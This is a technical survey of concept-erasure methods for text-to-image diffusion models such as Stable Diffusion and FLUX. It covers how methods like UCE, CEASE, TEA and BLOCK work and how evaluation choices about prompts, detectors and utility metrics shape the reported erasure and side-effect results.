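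### Calculating new weights directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the model in one calculation, which takes less than a minute, rather than in many small steps as fine-tuning does. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the matrices in the cross-attention layers. These matrices convert each word's embedding into a "key", which determines where in the picture the word matters, and a "value", which determines what it contributes there.

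The developer lists the concepts to erase, each with a replacement, and the concepts to preserve. For a style the replacement might be "art", and for nudity it is an empty prompt. UCE then looks for a new matrix W that sends each erased concept c_i to the old output of its replacement, v_i, and each preserved concept c_j to its own old output. It minimises the sum of the squared errors:

Σ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

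Like fitting a straight line to points, this problem has an exact solution:

W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The small T turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column multiplied by a row gives a matrix.

In an invented two-dimensional example of the formula, the old matrix is the identity, which leaves every embedding unchanged. "Van Gogh" has the embedding (1,0) and "painting" has (0,1). The developer wants a new matrix that sends "Van Gogh" to (0,1) and keeps "painting" at (0,1).

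- For Van Gogh, the column (0,1) times the row (1,0) gives a matrix with rows (0,0) and (1,0).
- For "painting", the column (0,1) times the row (0,1) gives rows (0,0) and (0,1).
- The first bracket is their sum, with rows (0,0) and (1,1).
- The second bracket has rows (1,0) and (0,1), so it is the identity, and its inverse changes nothing.

The new matrix therefore has rows (0,0) and (1,1). It sends both (1,0) and (0,1) to (0,1), as the developer wanted. Suppose that Munch, who is on neither list, has the embedding (0.6,0.8). The old matrix left this embedding unchanged, but the new one sends it to (0,1.4). The output has lost the component that distinguished Munch from a generic painting, and it is 40% longer than before. A matrix maps a mixture of two embeddings to the same mixture of their outputs, so changing the output for Van Gogh also changes the output for any concept whose embedding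 overlaps with his.

The developer can add Munch to the list of concepts to preserve, but in this small example the three demands then conflict, and protecting Munch weakens the erasure of Van Gogh. The formula now gives rows (0.18,0.24) and (0.82,0.76). Munch moves to (0.30,1.10), which halves the error in each coordinate, but Van Gogh moves to (0.18,0.82), keeping 18% of what made him distinctive. "Painting" also shifts a little.

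Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but that room is limited. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some with UCE and preserved the others. After 100 erasures, pictures generated from ordinary captions matched them nearly as well as the original model's did, with a CLIP score of 30.08 compared with 31.32. After 500, the score was 21.06 and the pictures were much less realistic.

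The formula also fails if the second bracket has no inverse, which would happen in the example if the developer preserved nothing. Later versions add a penalty for any change to the matrix, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) notes that the penalty guarantees an inverse and protects other concepts.

After UCE, some embeddings can also still produce the erased concept's old output. In the example with three demands, the embedding (−12.7,13.7) produces almost exactly (1,0), Van Gogh's old output. Gong and colleagues' method, RECE, applies UCE and then calculates which embedding would make the new matrices produce nearly the old output for "nudity". It erases that embedding too and repeats the process, all in about three seconds. Erasing these embeddings did a lot of damage to unrelated pictures until Gong and colleagues restricted the search to small embeddings.

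### Rotating the weights

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, blame UCE's side effects on the way it changes the weights. UCE in effect adds a correction to the old weight matrix, which can change the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. Their method instead multiplies the old matrix by an orthogonal matrix P, which rotates or reflects all the columns together, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same.

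A small experiment with the prompt "cat" suggests that a concept depends more on the direction of the weight vectors than on their length. Halving all the weights in the key and value matrices barely changed the cat. Rotating a whole matrix slightly changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture. The experiment used only one prompt, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

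Rotation also has a limit. It preserves the angle between any two outputs, so it can't move "Van Gogh" to "painting" while leaving "painting" where it was. In the two-dimensional example, the closest it can get is to move both by 45 degrees. To erase many concepts at once, Sun and colleagues don't require an exact match and instead adjust all the target directions together. Their method erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

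### Erasing concepts one after another

A provider rarely knows every unwanted concept in advance, so it may have to edit the same model repeatedly as artists and film studios object. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another. Before the edits, a classifier recognised celebrities they wanted to keep in 70.6% of the model's pictures. After 100 successive UCE edits, it recognised them in none, and pictures for ordinary captions were also much worse. Prompts for some erased celebrities produced noise instead of an anonymous person.

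Wu and colleagues trace the damage to two causes. Every edit uses the same replacement, "a person", so any prompt that resembles it can slightly trigger all the edits. The edits also push the output in overlapping directions, so their side effects reinforce one another. With 100 edits, the total side effect has 100 terms from single edits and 9,900 from ordered pairs of edits. Their method, CEASE, prevents new edits from changing the replacement. When it detects interference, it also removes any part of the new edit that points in the main directions of earlier edits. After 100 edits with CEASE, the classifier still recognised the other celebrities in 65.9% of pictures.

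A provider that keeps the original weights can instead return to them for each update and recalculate all the edits together, which takes about a minute with UCE. This avoids the build-up from repeated edits, but not the crowding that damaged UCE's results at 500 artists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists methods that combine training with direct calculation to handle more edits, including EMCID, which makes over 1,000 changes at once.

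### Changing the text encoder instead

Several recent methods change how the model represents the request and leave the image network unchanged. In *TEA*, Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) pair prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" with harmless versions such as "a woman in summer dress in garden". They train a discriminator network to identify which kind of prompt an embedding came from. At the same time, they train the text encoder to make the two kinds indistinguishable, with a penalty for moving the harmless embeddings. The training takes seconds.

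Farashah and colleagues prove a limit on how often risky prompts can still produce the concept. That rate is at most the rate for harmless prompts plus the largest difference that any classifier in a suitably broad class could achieve between the shares of risky and harmless embeddings it flags. If harmless prompts produced nudity 1% of the time, and the best such classifier flagged 60% of risky embeddings and 50% of harmless ones, risky prompts could produce nudity at most 11% of the time. The guarantee holds only for the kinds of prompt in the risky and harmless sets, and the discriminator used in training may find a smaller difference than the best classifier would.

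The location of the change inside the encoder also matters. Earlier research found that visual attributes are concentrated in the encoder's first block of layers. When Lee and colleagues scrambled that block's output for nudity prompts, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 24.81% to 0.75%. But pictures also matched ordinary captions much less closely, because the first block handles basic features that many concepts share. Their method, HiRM, still changes only the first block's weights, but it sets the training target at the last block, where the encoder has assembled the full meaning.

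HiRM's altered encoder also works with FLUX, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs, without further training. But because the encoder is easy to swap, someone who runs an open-weight model can download the original and put it back.

### Methods for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in two ways that matter for removing a concept. They predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move to become a finished one, while version 1.4 predicts noise. They also process text and image together in shared attention layers, so they have no separate cross-attention layers to edit.

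ESD's idea still works with velocities in place of noise predictions, and the target becomes v(x) − h[v(x,c) − v(x)]. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version that adds a penalty on attention to the word for the concept. It also describes DVE, a method that needs no training and treats a concept as a direction in the velocities. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as optimising a reward.

Most published results concern the first generation of Stable Diffusion, which dates from 2022, and fewer cover newer models. Li and colleagues list 22 earlier methods and show which models each one was tested on in its original paper or supports in its official code. Nineteen cover the first generation of Stable Diffusion, five cover FLUX and one covers Stable Diffusion 3. The list omits at least one method, TEA, which Farashah and colleagues tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

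Kumar and colleagues found that they could intervene in a narrow layer, shared by many new models, through which information from the text encoder enters the image network. Their method, BLOCK, replaces this layer with a "transcoder", which spreads the information over a much larger set of features and keeps only the few strongest active. They train it to reproduce the old layer's output, which doesn't require generating any pictures. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, they then find the features that respond to "Van Gogh" and redirect them. BLOCK works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. It also works on Infinity, which builds a picture from low to high resolution, although erasure methods for diffusion usually don't carry over to such models.

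They describe the change as non-removable, even for someone with full access to the model, because the network can't run without the layer. That is true of the edited model alone, but the original weights of FLUX.1-dev, the version they tested, are already public, and anyone who has them can put the old layer back. Erasure can therefore protect an open-weight model only if the publisher edits the model before first releasing it.

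### Erasure in a live service

The clearest known case is Civitai, a website where people share image models and generate pictures with them. In April 2024 it announced that it could "retroactively remove the concept of children" from existing models. It used semi-permeable membranes (SPMs), small modules that each block one concept and can be moved from one model to another. According to Civitai's published instructions, it trains one SPM for each concept and then merges them. Removing the concept of children addresses the problem of models combining it with adult content, while leaving adult content available. However, users can no longer generate innocent pictures of children either.

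Civitai told Thorn that it used SPMs when people generated pictures on its own servers. Portnoff notes that Civitai did not require them in models that people downloaded from the site, and had not yet covered every version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is known to be able to produce child abuse images. These are Civitai's own statements, which Thorn did not audit. Thorn's *Three-Month Progress Report #2* (2024) updated Civitai's figures but not the description of its measures. These documents all date from 2024, so they don't show whether Civitai still uses SPMs.

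Larger providers may use erasure without announcing it. Stability AI reports safeguards "at the platform API level and model level", which may or may not include erasure. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 doesn't describe removing concepts from the finished model. A hosted service has less need for erasure because its users can't switch off the filters.

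## How is erasure strength measured?

To measure erasure strength, researchers choose requests, generate pictures from them, run a detector over the pictures and count how many it flags. The steps are the same whichever method removed the concept, but researchers' choices at each step can greatly change the result, even for the same model.

The choice of prompts alone can change whether one model appears to produce more or less nudity than another. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 with version 2.1, whose developers had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. They used four sets of prompts and the same detector each time. Version 2.1 produced 12% fewer nude pictures than version 1.4 on one set, but between 3% and 16% more on the other three.

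### Choosing the requests

Version 2.1 did better on the I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) set. Its creators searched Lexica, a website of generated pictures and their prompts, for 26 words and phrases linked to inappropriate content. They took the first 250 prompts for each and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts.

I2P is a weak test of nudity because most of its prompts don't produce any. Chen and colleagues generated one picture per prompt with the unaltered version 1.4, and three experts labelled each picture. By majority vote, 15.5% of the pictures, or about 730, showed nudity. A company that had removed nothing from the model could therefore report that 84% of its I2P pictures contained no nudity.

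| Prompt set | Prompts | Pictures | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 4,703 | 15.5% | 10.1% | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| 4chan | 500 | 1,500 | 15.0% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| Lexica | 404 | 1,212 | 13.8% | 10.1% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Template | 30 | 600 | 27.3% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 75.8% |

A set of shocking prompts can be an easy test. The 4chan prompts come from a message board known for offensive posts, and software rated the text of every one as highly toxic. They still led to the fewest unsafe pictures, probably because many are opinions that give the model little to draw. The 30 Template prompts, which insert different phrases into one fixed sentence, led to the most unsafe pictures.

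To allow for prompts that never produced the concept in the first place, Chen and colleagues report the erasure proportion, which compares the altered model with the original:

EP = (N_original − N) / N_original

The erasure proportion is (N_original − N) / N_original, where N_original is the number of pictures the detector flags from the original model and N is the number it flags after erasure. If erasure reduced the number of nude pictures from 730 to 146, the erasure proportion would be 80%. The proportion is negative if the altered model produces more flagged pictures than the original did.

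### Naming the concept or describing it

A direct prompt contains little more than the concept's name, such as "an image of a dog". A detailed prompt includes the name in a longer description of a scene, such as "a muddy dog asleep on a red sofa beside a window". A translated prompt uses another language, such as "un perro" in Spanish, to test whether the removal covers more than the English word. An indirect prompt describes the dog without naming it, for example as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail".

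An erasure method that breaks the link between a concept's name and its image can do well on direct prompts but badly on indirect ones. *EMMA* measured this difference for 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven unsafe categories. Its 13 metrics cover erasing ability, retaining ability, efficiency, image quality and social bias. Five of them measure erasure strength, using prompts with the plain name, the name with a prefix attached ("cutecat"), a synonym ("kitten"), a short description or a long one. None of the prompts are translations, so the benchmark doesn't test one easy way to get around the erasure of an English name.

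*EMMA* tested five erasure methods, generating 30 pictures for each prompt. Its strength score is the share of pictures in which a classifier does not find the erased concept. The table instead shows the share in which the classifier did find it, for UCE, which edits the cross-attention layers by direct calculation. The reductions are calculated by applying the erasure proportion to *EMMA*'s averages.

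| Concepts | Name: original model | Name: after UCE | Reduction | Long description: original model | Long description: after UCE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.3% | 17.4% | 82% | 76.8% | 26.2% | 66% |
| Celebrities | 89.7% | 0.3% | over 99% | 7.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Art styles | 67.8% | 4.7% | 93% | 10.9% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Unsafe content | 52.9% | 37.6% | 29% | 39.4% | 33.3% | 15% |
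| Logos | 42.7% | 6.4% | 85% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 27% |

When *EMMA* tested prompts that describe an art style at length without naming the artist, the unaltered model already scored 89.1% for erasure, because it rarely reproduced an artist's style without the name. UCE raised the score to 94.0%, removing less than half of the remaining cases where the style appeared. UCE scored about the same (95.3%) on prompts that name the artist, but most of its score on the descriptions isn't due to UCE. The unaltered model also rarely reproduced celebrities from descriptions. It drew a recognisable likeness in only 7.5% of pictures, although people could usually identify the celebrity from the description.

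The results for objects are more informative because the original model drew the object in 77% of pictures when given a long description, often enough for a drop to show. After erasure with UCE, the object still appeared in 26%. MACE, a method that combines direct calculation with small trained modules, scored 98.6% when the prompt named the object but only 70.5% on long descriptions.

### Generating the pictures

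The same prompt produces a different picture for each seed, the number that determines the starting noise. A fair comparison therefore uses the same prompts and seeds for the original and altered models. If a tester uses new seeds for the altered model, some of the difference in their pictures will be due to chance. Gandikota and colleagues used matching prompts and seeds for I2P, which supplies a seed with each prompt.

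The number of pictures per prompt also matters. If each prompt produces nudity in 10% of its pictures, counting pictures gives a rate of 10%, while counting prompts with at least one nude picture in ten gives about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The 600 pictures in the Template set come from only 30 prompts, so, as with OpenAI's repeated prompts, they are weaker evidence than pictures from 600 different prompts would be.

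### What each detector measures

A single study can produce hundreds of thousands of pictures, so people rarely check them all themselves. They use an automatic detector, and the choice of detector depends on the concept.

| Detector | Output | When it counts a picture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Body parts, each with a confidence score | A listed part scores above a threshold, from 0.45 to 0.8 in recent papers | Flags bare skin on clothed people |
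| Q16 | A score for inappropriate content in general | The score passes a threshold, such as 0.7 | Doesn't identify the kind of content |
| Object classifier | A probability for each object on a fixed list | The target ranks first or passes a threshold | Less reliable on pictures from altered models |
| Style classifier | A probability for each artist on a fixed list | The target artist ranks first | Can't recognise artists who aren't on the list |
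| CLIP score | Similarity between a picture and a text | Usually no threshold, and lower means better erased | Also falls when the picture is ruined |
| Vision-language judge | An answer to a written question | "Yes" is more likely than "no" | Depends on the wording of the question |

#### NudeNet and its possible replacements

NudeNet is the usual detector for nudity, but papers that use it often measure different things. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) used two versions of NudeNet and counted four body parts on one benchmark and six on others, to match earlier work on each. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine parts, including feet, armpits and bellies, so an image of a woman in sandals and a summer dress could count as nude.

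NudeNet also makes mistakes about the body parts it is meant to find. Farashah and colleagues ran it on pictures that the unaltered FLUX.1-dev had made from MMA, a set of prompts designed to get past safeguards. NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the pictures, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language judge, flagged 11.5% of the same ones. After the researchers applied their own erasure method, TEA, NudeNet flagged 12.2% and LlavaGuard 0.3%. Their examples of pictures that NudeNet still flagged show clothed people with a bare midriff, shoulder or upper chest.

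The choice of detector affects the size of the improvement as well as the final rate. TEA's erasure proportion is 82% when measured with NudeNet and 97% with LlavaGuard. The examples are good evidence that NudeNet raises false alarms, but LlavaGuard may miss real nudity, so they don't show that its lower figures are correct. Farashah and colleagues used NudeNet for their main results so that readers could compare them with earlier work, although LlavaGuard would have made their method look better.

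Other researchers have tried to reduce the false alarms. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raised NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 and reported its results alongside those of a vision-language judge. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) used a different model, ImageGuard, to confirm nudity in the pictures they collected for training.

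*VisualErase* (2026) adopted a stricter rule that counts only recognisable explicit anatomy. On a check of 83 pictures, the rule caught 15 of 19 real cases and raised no false alarms on the other 64. That is a clear gain in precision, but missing a fifth of real failures makes the method under test look more effective than it is. The check was also small. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%.

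#### Checking detectors against people

Chen and colleagues tested four detectors on their hand-labelled pictures. NudeNet was right about nudity 81.8% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored about the same, because only about a sixth of the pictures showed nudity. A detector called MHSC was right about horror 73.6% of the time but caught only 16% of the horror pictures. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge a detector when the concept is rare.

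Chen and colleagues chose a vision-language judge for their main experiments. They asked a model whether a picture shows a concept such as "nudity", and counted the picture if the probability of "yes" was above 0.5. The judge flagged 94.8% of the horror pictures, but its other published scores imply that about a quarter of its flags for horror were wrong. They found that it could mistake an unclear face for disturbing content. An erasure method that damages faces might therefore seem to leave horror in the model when it has only made the pictures worse.

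The evidence supports replacing NudeNet as the only nudity detector for generated pictures, and checking whatever replaces it. A tester can change a judge's definition of nudity, and therefore the score, by editing one sentence in the judge's instructions.

#### Objects, styles and CLIP scores

Object classifiers seem relatively reliable, because people mostly agree on what a bicycle is. *EMMA* compared the labels from three of these classifiers with labels that people had given the same pictures. The score was the number of objects that both the classifier and people listed, divided by the number that either listed. If people listed a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the classifier listed those three plus a suitcase, the score would be 3/4.

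The best classifier, ML-Decoder, averaged 0.97 on pictures from the unaltered model but only 0.68 on pictures from models with an object erased. A captioning model's score fell from 1.00 to 0.37. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, since the unaltered model received only direct prompts and the altered models also received descriptions. Erasure can also leave half-formed or merged objects, which are hard for any classifier to label.

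Style classifiers must choose from a fixed list of artists. The list in *EMMA* has 129. Another common classifier was trained on WikiArt, a collection of paintings, according to *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). If a classifier gives a picture a 40% probability of being a Van Gogh and 45% of being a Munch, the picture counts as a Munch and the erasure of Van Gogh as a success, even if most people would see a Van Gogh. Before any erasure, *EMMA*'s classifier recognised the right artist in only 67.8% of the pictures whose prompts named one.

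Some papers use CLIP scores instead. *RealEra* (2024) measured how closely pictures matched prompts that named the erased artist, and treated a lower score as better erasure. But the score falls for any mismatch, so a grey square might count as strong erasure. A threshold doesn't solve this. When *EMMA* tested CLIP as an object classifier, a handbag plainly in the picture scored 0.274, just above the threshold of 0.265.

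### How detector errors distort the score

Suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 5% of the pictures that don't show the concept. The rate it measures is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If 10 of every 100 pictures show nudity, the detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags, on average, 4.5 of the other 90, for a measured rate of 12.5%. If no pictures show nudity, it still flags 5%. A method that removed all the nudity would therefore appear to reduce it from 12.5% to 5%, an erasure proportion of 60% instead of 100%.

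A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the original model this gives (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%, which is correct. The correction is reliable only if the detector makes errors at the same rate on pictures from both models, and *EMMA*'s results for objects suggest that it often doesn't. Suppose erasure distorts bodies so much that the detector's recall falls to 50%, but as many pictures show nudity as before. The measured rate falls from 12.5% to 9.5%, which looks like a 24% reduction in nudity even though there was none.

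False alarms can also make a method look more effective than it is. If a method replaced all the clothed people with landscapes but left the nude ones unchanged, the false alarms would disappear and the measured nudity rate would fall from 12.5% to 8%. The best protection is to have people label a random sample of pictures from each model, including pictures the detector did not flag.

### Counting pictures or body parts

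Many papers report the total number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detects across all the I2P pictures, so one picture can count several times. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reported these counts for a model that builds pictures from low to high resolution. NudeNet made 1,042 detections in the unaltered model's pictures, of which 711 were armpits, bellies and feet.

| Detections on I2P | Original model | After UCE | Change |
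|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 711 | 288 | −59% |
| Female breasts, genitals, buttocks and anus | 303 | 345 | +14% |
| Male breasts | 28 | 13 | −54% |
| Total | 1,042 | 646 | −38% |

UCE reduced total detections by more than a third, but nearly all of that drop came from armpit detections, which fell from 485 to 104. Detections that most people would call nudity went up. *ScaleErasure* proposes a rival method, and UCE was not designed for this kind of model, so the figures are not a fair test of UCE. They do show why a total should be reported with the separate counts.

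To measure this problem, Chen and colleagues propose subtracting the erasure proportion for other body parts from the proportion for sexual body parts. A positive result means that the method mainly removed what it was supposed to. SalUn, a method that trains on unsafe pictures, scored −6.4 percentage points. They suggest that SalUn had learned to associate the whole body with nudity.

### The same methods with different targets

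A method's score can also depend on which words the researcher chooses to erase. Chen and colleagues applied 13 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the settings from the original papers. They first erased nudity with one word, "nudity", and then with four. In another test, they erased nudity, violence and horror together with 14 words. The table gives the erasure proportions on I2P for four of the methods. The first two columns are based on nude pictures, and the last is based on pictures with any of the three themes.

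| Method | Nudity, one word | Nudity, four words | All three themes, 14 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 93.8% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 81.6% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| UCE | 48.6% | 64.6% | 23.3% |
| ESD-u | 72.1% | 64.0% | 6.4% |

ESD-u removed nearly three-quarters of the nudity when that was its only target, but hardly any unsafe content when it had to erase everything at once. On the 4chan prompts, it produced slightly more unsafe pictures than the original model. Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning methods like ESD need different settings for different concepts, so better tuning might have raised its score. The extra words helped UCE erase nudity but weakened ESD-u and AdvUnlearn.

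Horror was the hardest theme for the fine-tuning methods. Nudity and violence usually involve something visible, such as a body part or blood, while horror can depend on the mood of a whole scene. A provider that cites its result for nudity as evidence of its control over "unsafe content" is therefore likely to overstate that control.

### A common toolkit

Results from different papers are hard to compare because so many choices affect the score. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a free software library that runs 12 erasure methods through the same tests. Its nine metrics cover erasure strength on I2P, resistance to three kinds of deliberate attack, picture quality and the ability to draw other things. Other researchers can add their own methods and metrics, and each run saves its full settings so that others can repeat it.

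The library removes many accidental differences between papers, such as the number of prompts or the version of a method, but it can't correct an error that every test shares. If all 12 methods are tested with the same weak prompts and oversensitive detector, the comparison will be consistent but may still be wrong. Mansi and colleagues don't name the detector used for the I2P score in their paper, so a reader has to find it in the software or its documentation.

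The toolkit's coverage is also narrow. All the methods run on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a close variant, and the public leaderboard compares them only on nudity. Mansi and colleagues plan to add newer versions of Stable Diffusion and more concepts.

### Why scores for nudity, styles and objects aren't comparable

In *EMMA*'s tests with direct prompts, UCE scored 95.3% for art styles, 82.6% for objects and 62.4% for unsafe content. The unaltered model scored 32.2%, 5.7% and 47.1% on the same prompts. Because these starting points differ so much, UCE's scores alone don't show that styles are the easiest to erase.

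The score also depends on how often the detector gives false positives. A style classifier choosing among 129 artists will seldom pick Van Gogh by accident, so complete erasure can score close to 100%. For unsafe content, *EMMA* used three detectors, NudeNet, Q16 and ML-Decoder, and a bare shoulder or an unpleasant scene may trigger one of them even in a harmless image. Complete erasure might then score well below 100%, and finding out how far below requires checking the images by hand.

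Failures with the same score can also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A model that still draws a tench, a kind of fish, in 5% of pictures has a harmless flaw, while one that produces sexual pictures of children at that rate would be unusable. If a provider averaged its scores for nudity, styles and objects, it could raise the average by adding more objects that are easy to erase.

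## What does removal cost users who ask for something else?

Removing a concept can affect users who never ask for it. Suppose a provider has removed Van Gogh's style. Someone who asks for a photograph of a church may get a worse picture than before, and someone who asks for a church and a red barn may get only the barn. Someone who asks for Munch's style may get skies without his swirls. A filter may also block a request for a picture of museum visitors looking at a Van Gogh. Researchers measure these four losses separately, and each measure misses some problems.

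| Loss | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worse pictures in general | FID | Whether a picture matches its request |
| Pictures that don't match the request | CLIP score, or questions about the picture | For CLIP, which colour or size belongs to which object |
| Damage to related concepts | How often a classifier recognises look-alikes, similar styles and so on | Relations that the tester didn't think of |
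| Over-refusal | Share of permitted requests that the service blocks | Requests that the service quietly rewrites |

### Picture quality and match to the request

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a large set of generated pictures with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into 2,048 numbers that describe its content. The tester then calculates the average of these numbers for each set (μ) and a matrix of how they vary together (Σ):

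FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here r stands for real and g for generated, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If Inception produced only one number per picture, the formula would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real pictures had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated pictures had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID would be (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. A lower FID is better, and the standard deviation term raises it when a model's pictures are good but too much alike.

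Gandikota and colleagues calculated FID for ESD with 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and many later papers also use COCO. Stronger erasure can raise FID, which is worse. *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025) tested one method for erasing nudity at two strengths. The gentler version reduced the count of exposed body parts from 1,234 to 224, with an FID of 27.33. The stronger one reduced it to 180, but its FID was 29.64.

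However, FID doesn't measure whether each image matches its caption. If a model drew a dog for every cat caption and a cat for every dog caption, with equal numbers of each, its FID might not change.

The CLIP score compares each picture with its request. To measure utility, testers use it on requests that the removal shouldn't affect, so here a higher score is better. The scale is easy to misread because even a bad mismatch scores well above zero. CLIP is also poor at matching adjectives to nouns, so it may hardly distinguish a blue couch beside a green plant from a green couch beside a blue plant.

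Question-and-answer checks are more precise. In Gecko, one such check, a language model turns the request into questions, and a vision-language model answers them by looking at the picture. The score is the share of correct answers. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a tiger on a rocky outcrop under a blue sky. After "cat" was erased with MACE, the model drew the scenery without the tiger. The picture still earned points on the questions about the scenery, but it failed a question about the animal, which identified what was missing.

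Even this score can understate the harm. For concepts that were meant to stay, erasure with UCE lowered the Gecko score only from 77.6% to 74.3%. But when the request was for something that looks like the erased concept, the score on questions about whether an object was present fell from 89.0% to 80.3% with UCE and to 67.1% with MACE.

### Why a good average can hide heavy damage

An average score over everyday captions can hide damage to concepts close to the erased one. If only 50 of 10,000 captions involve such concepts and the altered model fails on all 50, the average success rate falls by at most half a percentage point. *Beyond Text Prompts* makes this criticism of COCO, whose captions mostly have little to do with the concepts that researchers erase. The paper proposes testing things with a similar shape or setting instead, such as a camera after erasing "gun".

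In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) found hidden damage in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which various methods had erased nudity. They tested whether these versions could still count, place and combine ordinary objects. They also had ChatGPT make 200 nudity prompts harmless, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man", and scored the results with a question-and-answer check. The table gives some of their results, and its middle columns show how often the model drew what the prompt described.

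| Method | FID | One object | Two objects | Right number of objects | Score on the harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 17.87 | 92.5% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 0.273 |
| ACE | 18.34 | 93.8% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 0.233 |
| UCE | 18.24 | 92.8% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 0.268 |
| ESD | 17.96 | 90.3% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 0.248 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.48 | 93.1% | 19.9% | 25.9% | 0.097 |
| SalUn | 22.97 | 32.8% | 3.5% | 9.7% | 0.070 |
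| EraseDiff | 73.11 | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.020 |

AdvUnlearn's FID hardly changed, and its model drew single objects as well as the original did. But the score on harmless requests for people fell by 64.5%, and the model drew two requested objects together little more than half as often as before, often leaving out the first one. A provider that published only the FID and single-object results could claim that the removal did not harm other requests. AdvUnlearn's default settings may help to explain the good FID. According to Amara and colleagues, the method uses COCO prompts in training as examples of what to preserve, so a test on COCO captions checks the same kind of request it was trained to preserve.

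A badly damaged model can still keep much of its CLIP score. EraseDiff's model could hardly draw anything, but it scored 0.140 on another set of neutral prompts, more than half the original model's 0.247.

The evidence on object placement is weaker because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already very bad at it. On one test, it put objects in the right position in only 3.3% of pictures. UCE's score was 38.5% lower, but the published percentages are consistent with a fall from only 13 correct pictures to 8. On a second test, 16 of 17 altered models also scored lower, so the damage is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

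ACE shows that such damage can be avoided. It removed nudity on 99.5% of the test prompts while keeping the model's ability to combine and count objects, although the model's score on harmless requests for people still fell by about 15%.

### Damage to related concepts

An edit to the weights tends to spread to concepts whose embeddings resemble the target's. EraseBench, the benchmark that Amara and colleagues built at Google with university researchers, looks for this damage where it is most likely. It contains over 100 concepts in four kinds of relationship:

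- objects that look alike, such as a cat and a tiger
- artists with similar styles, such as Van Gogh and Cézanne
- members of the same broader category, such as a goldfish and a guppy
- things that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon.

Researchers erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated ten pictures for each prompt about a related concept, and used CLIP to check whether each picture showed the requested concept.

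| Method | Erased object still recognised | Look-alike objects recognised | Similar artists recognised | Paired concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

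Removal did the most damage to requests for other artists' styles. After Receler erased one painter, CLIP recognised similar painters in the generated images only a third as often as before. Receler also reduced recognition of members of the same category as the erased concept, from 92.1% to 36.7%.

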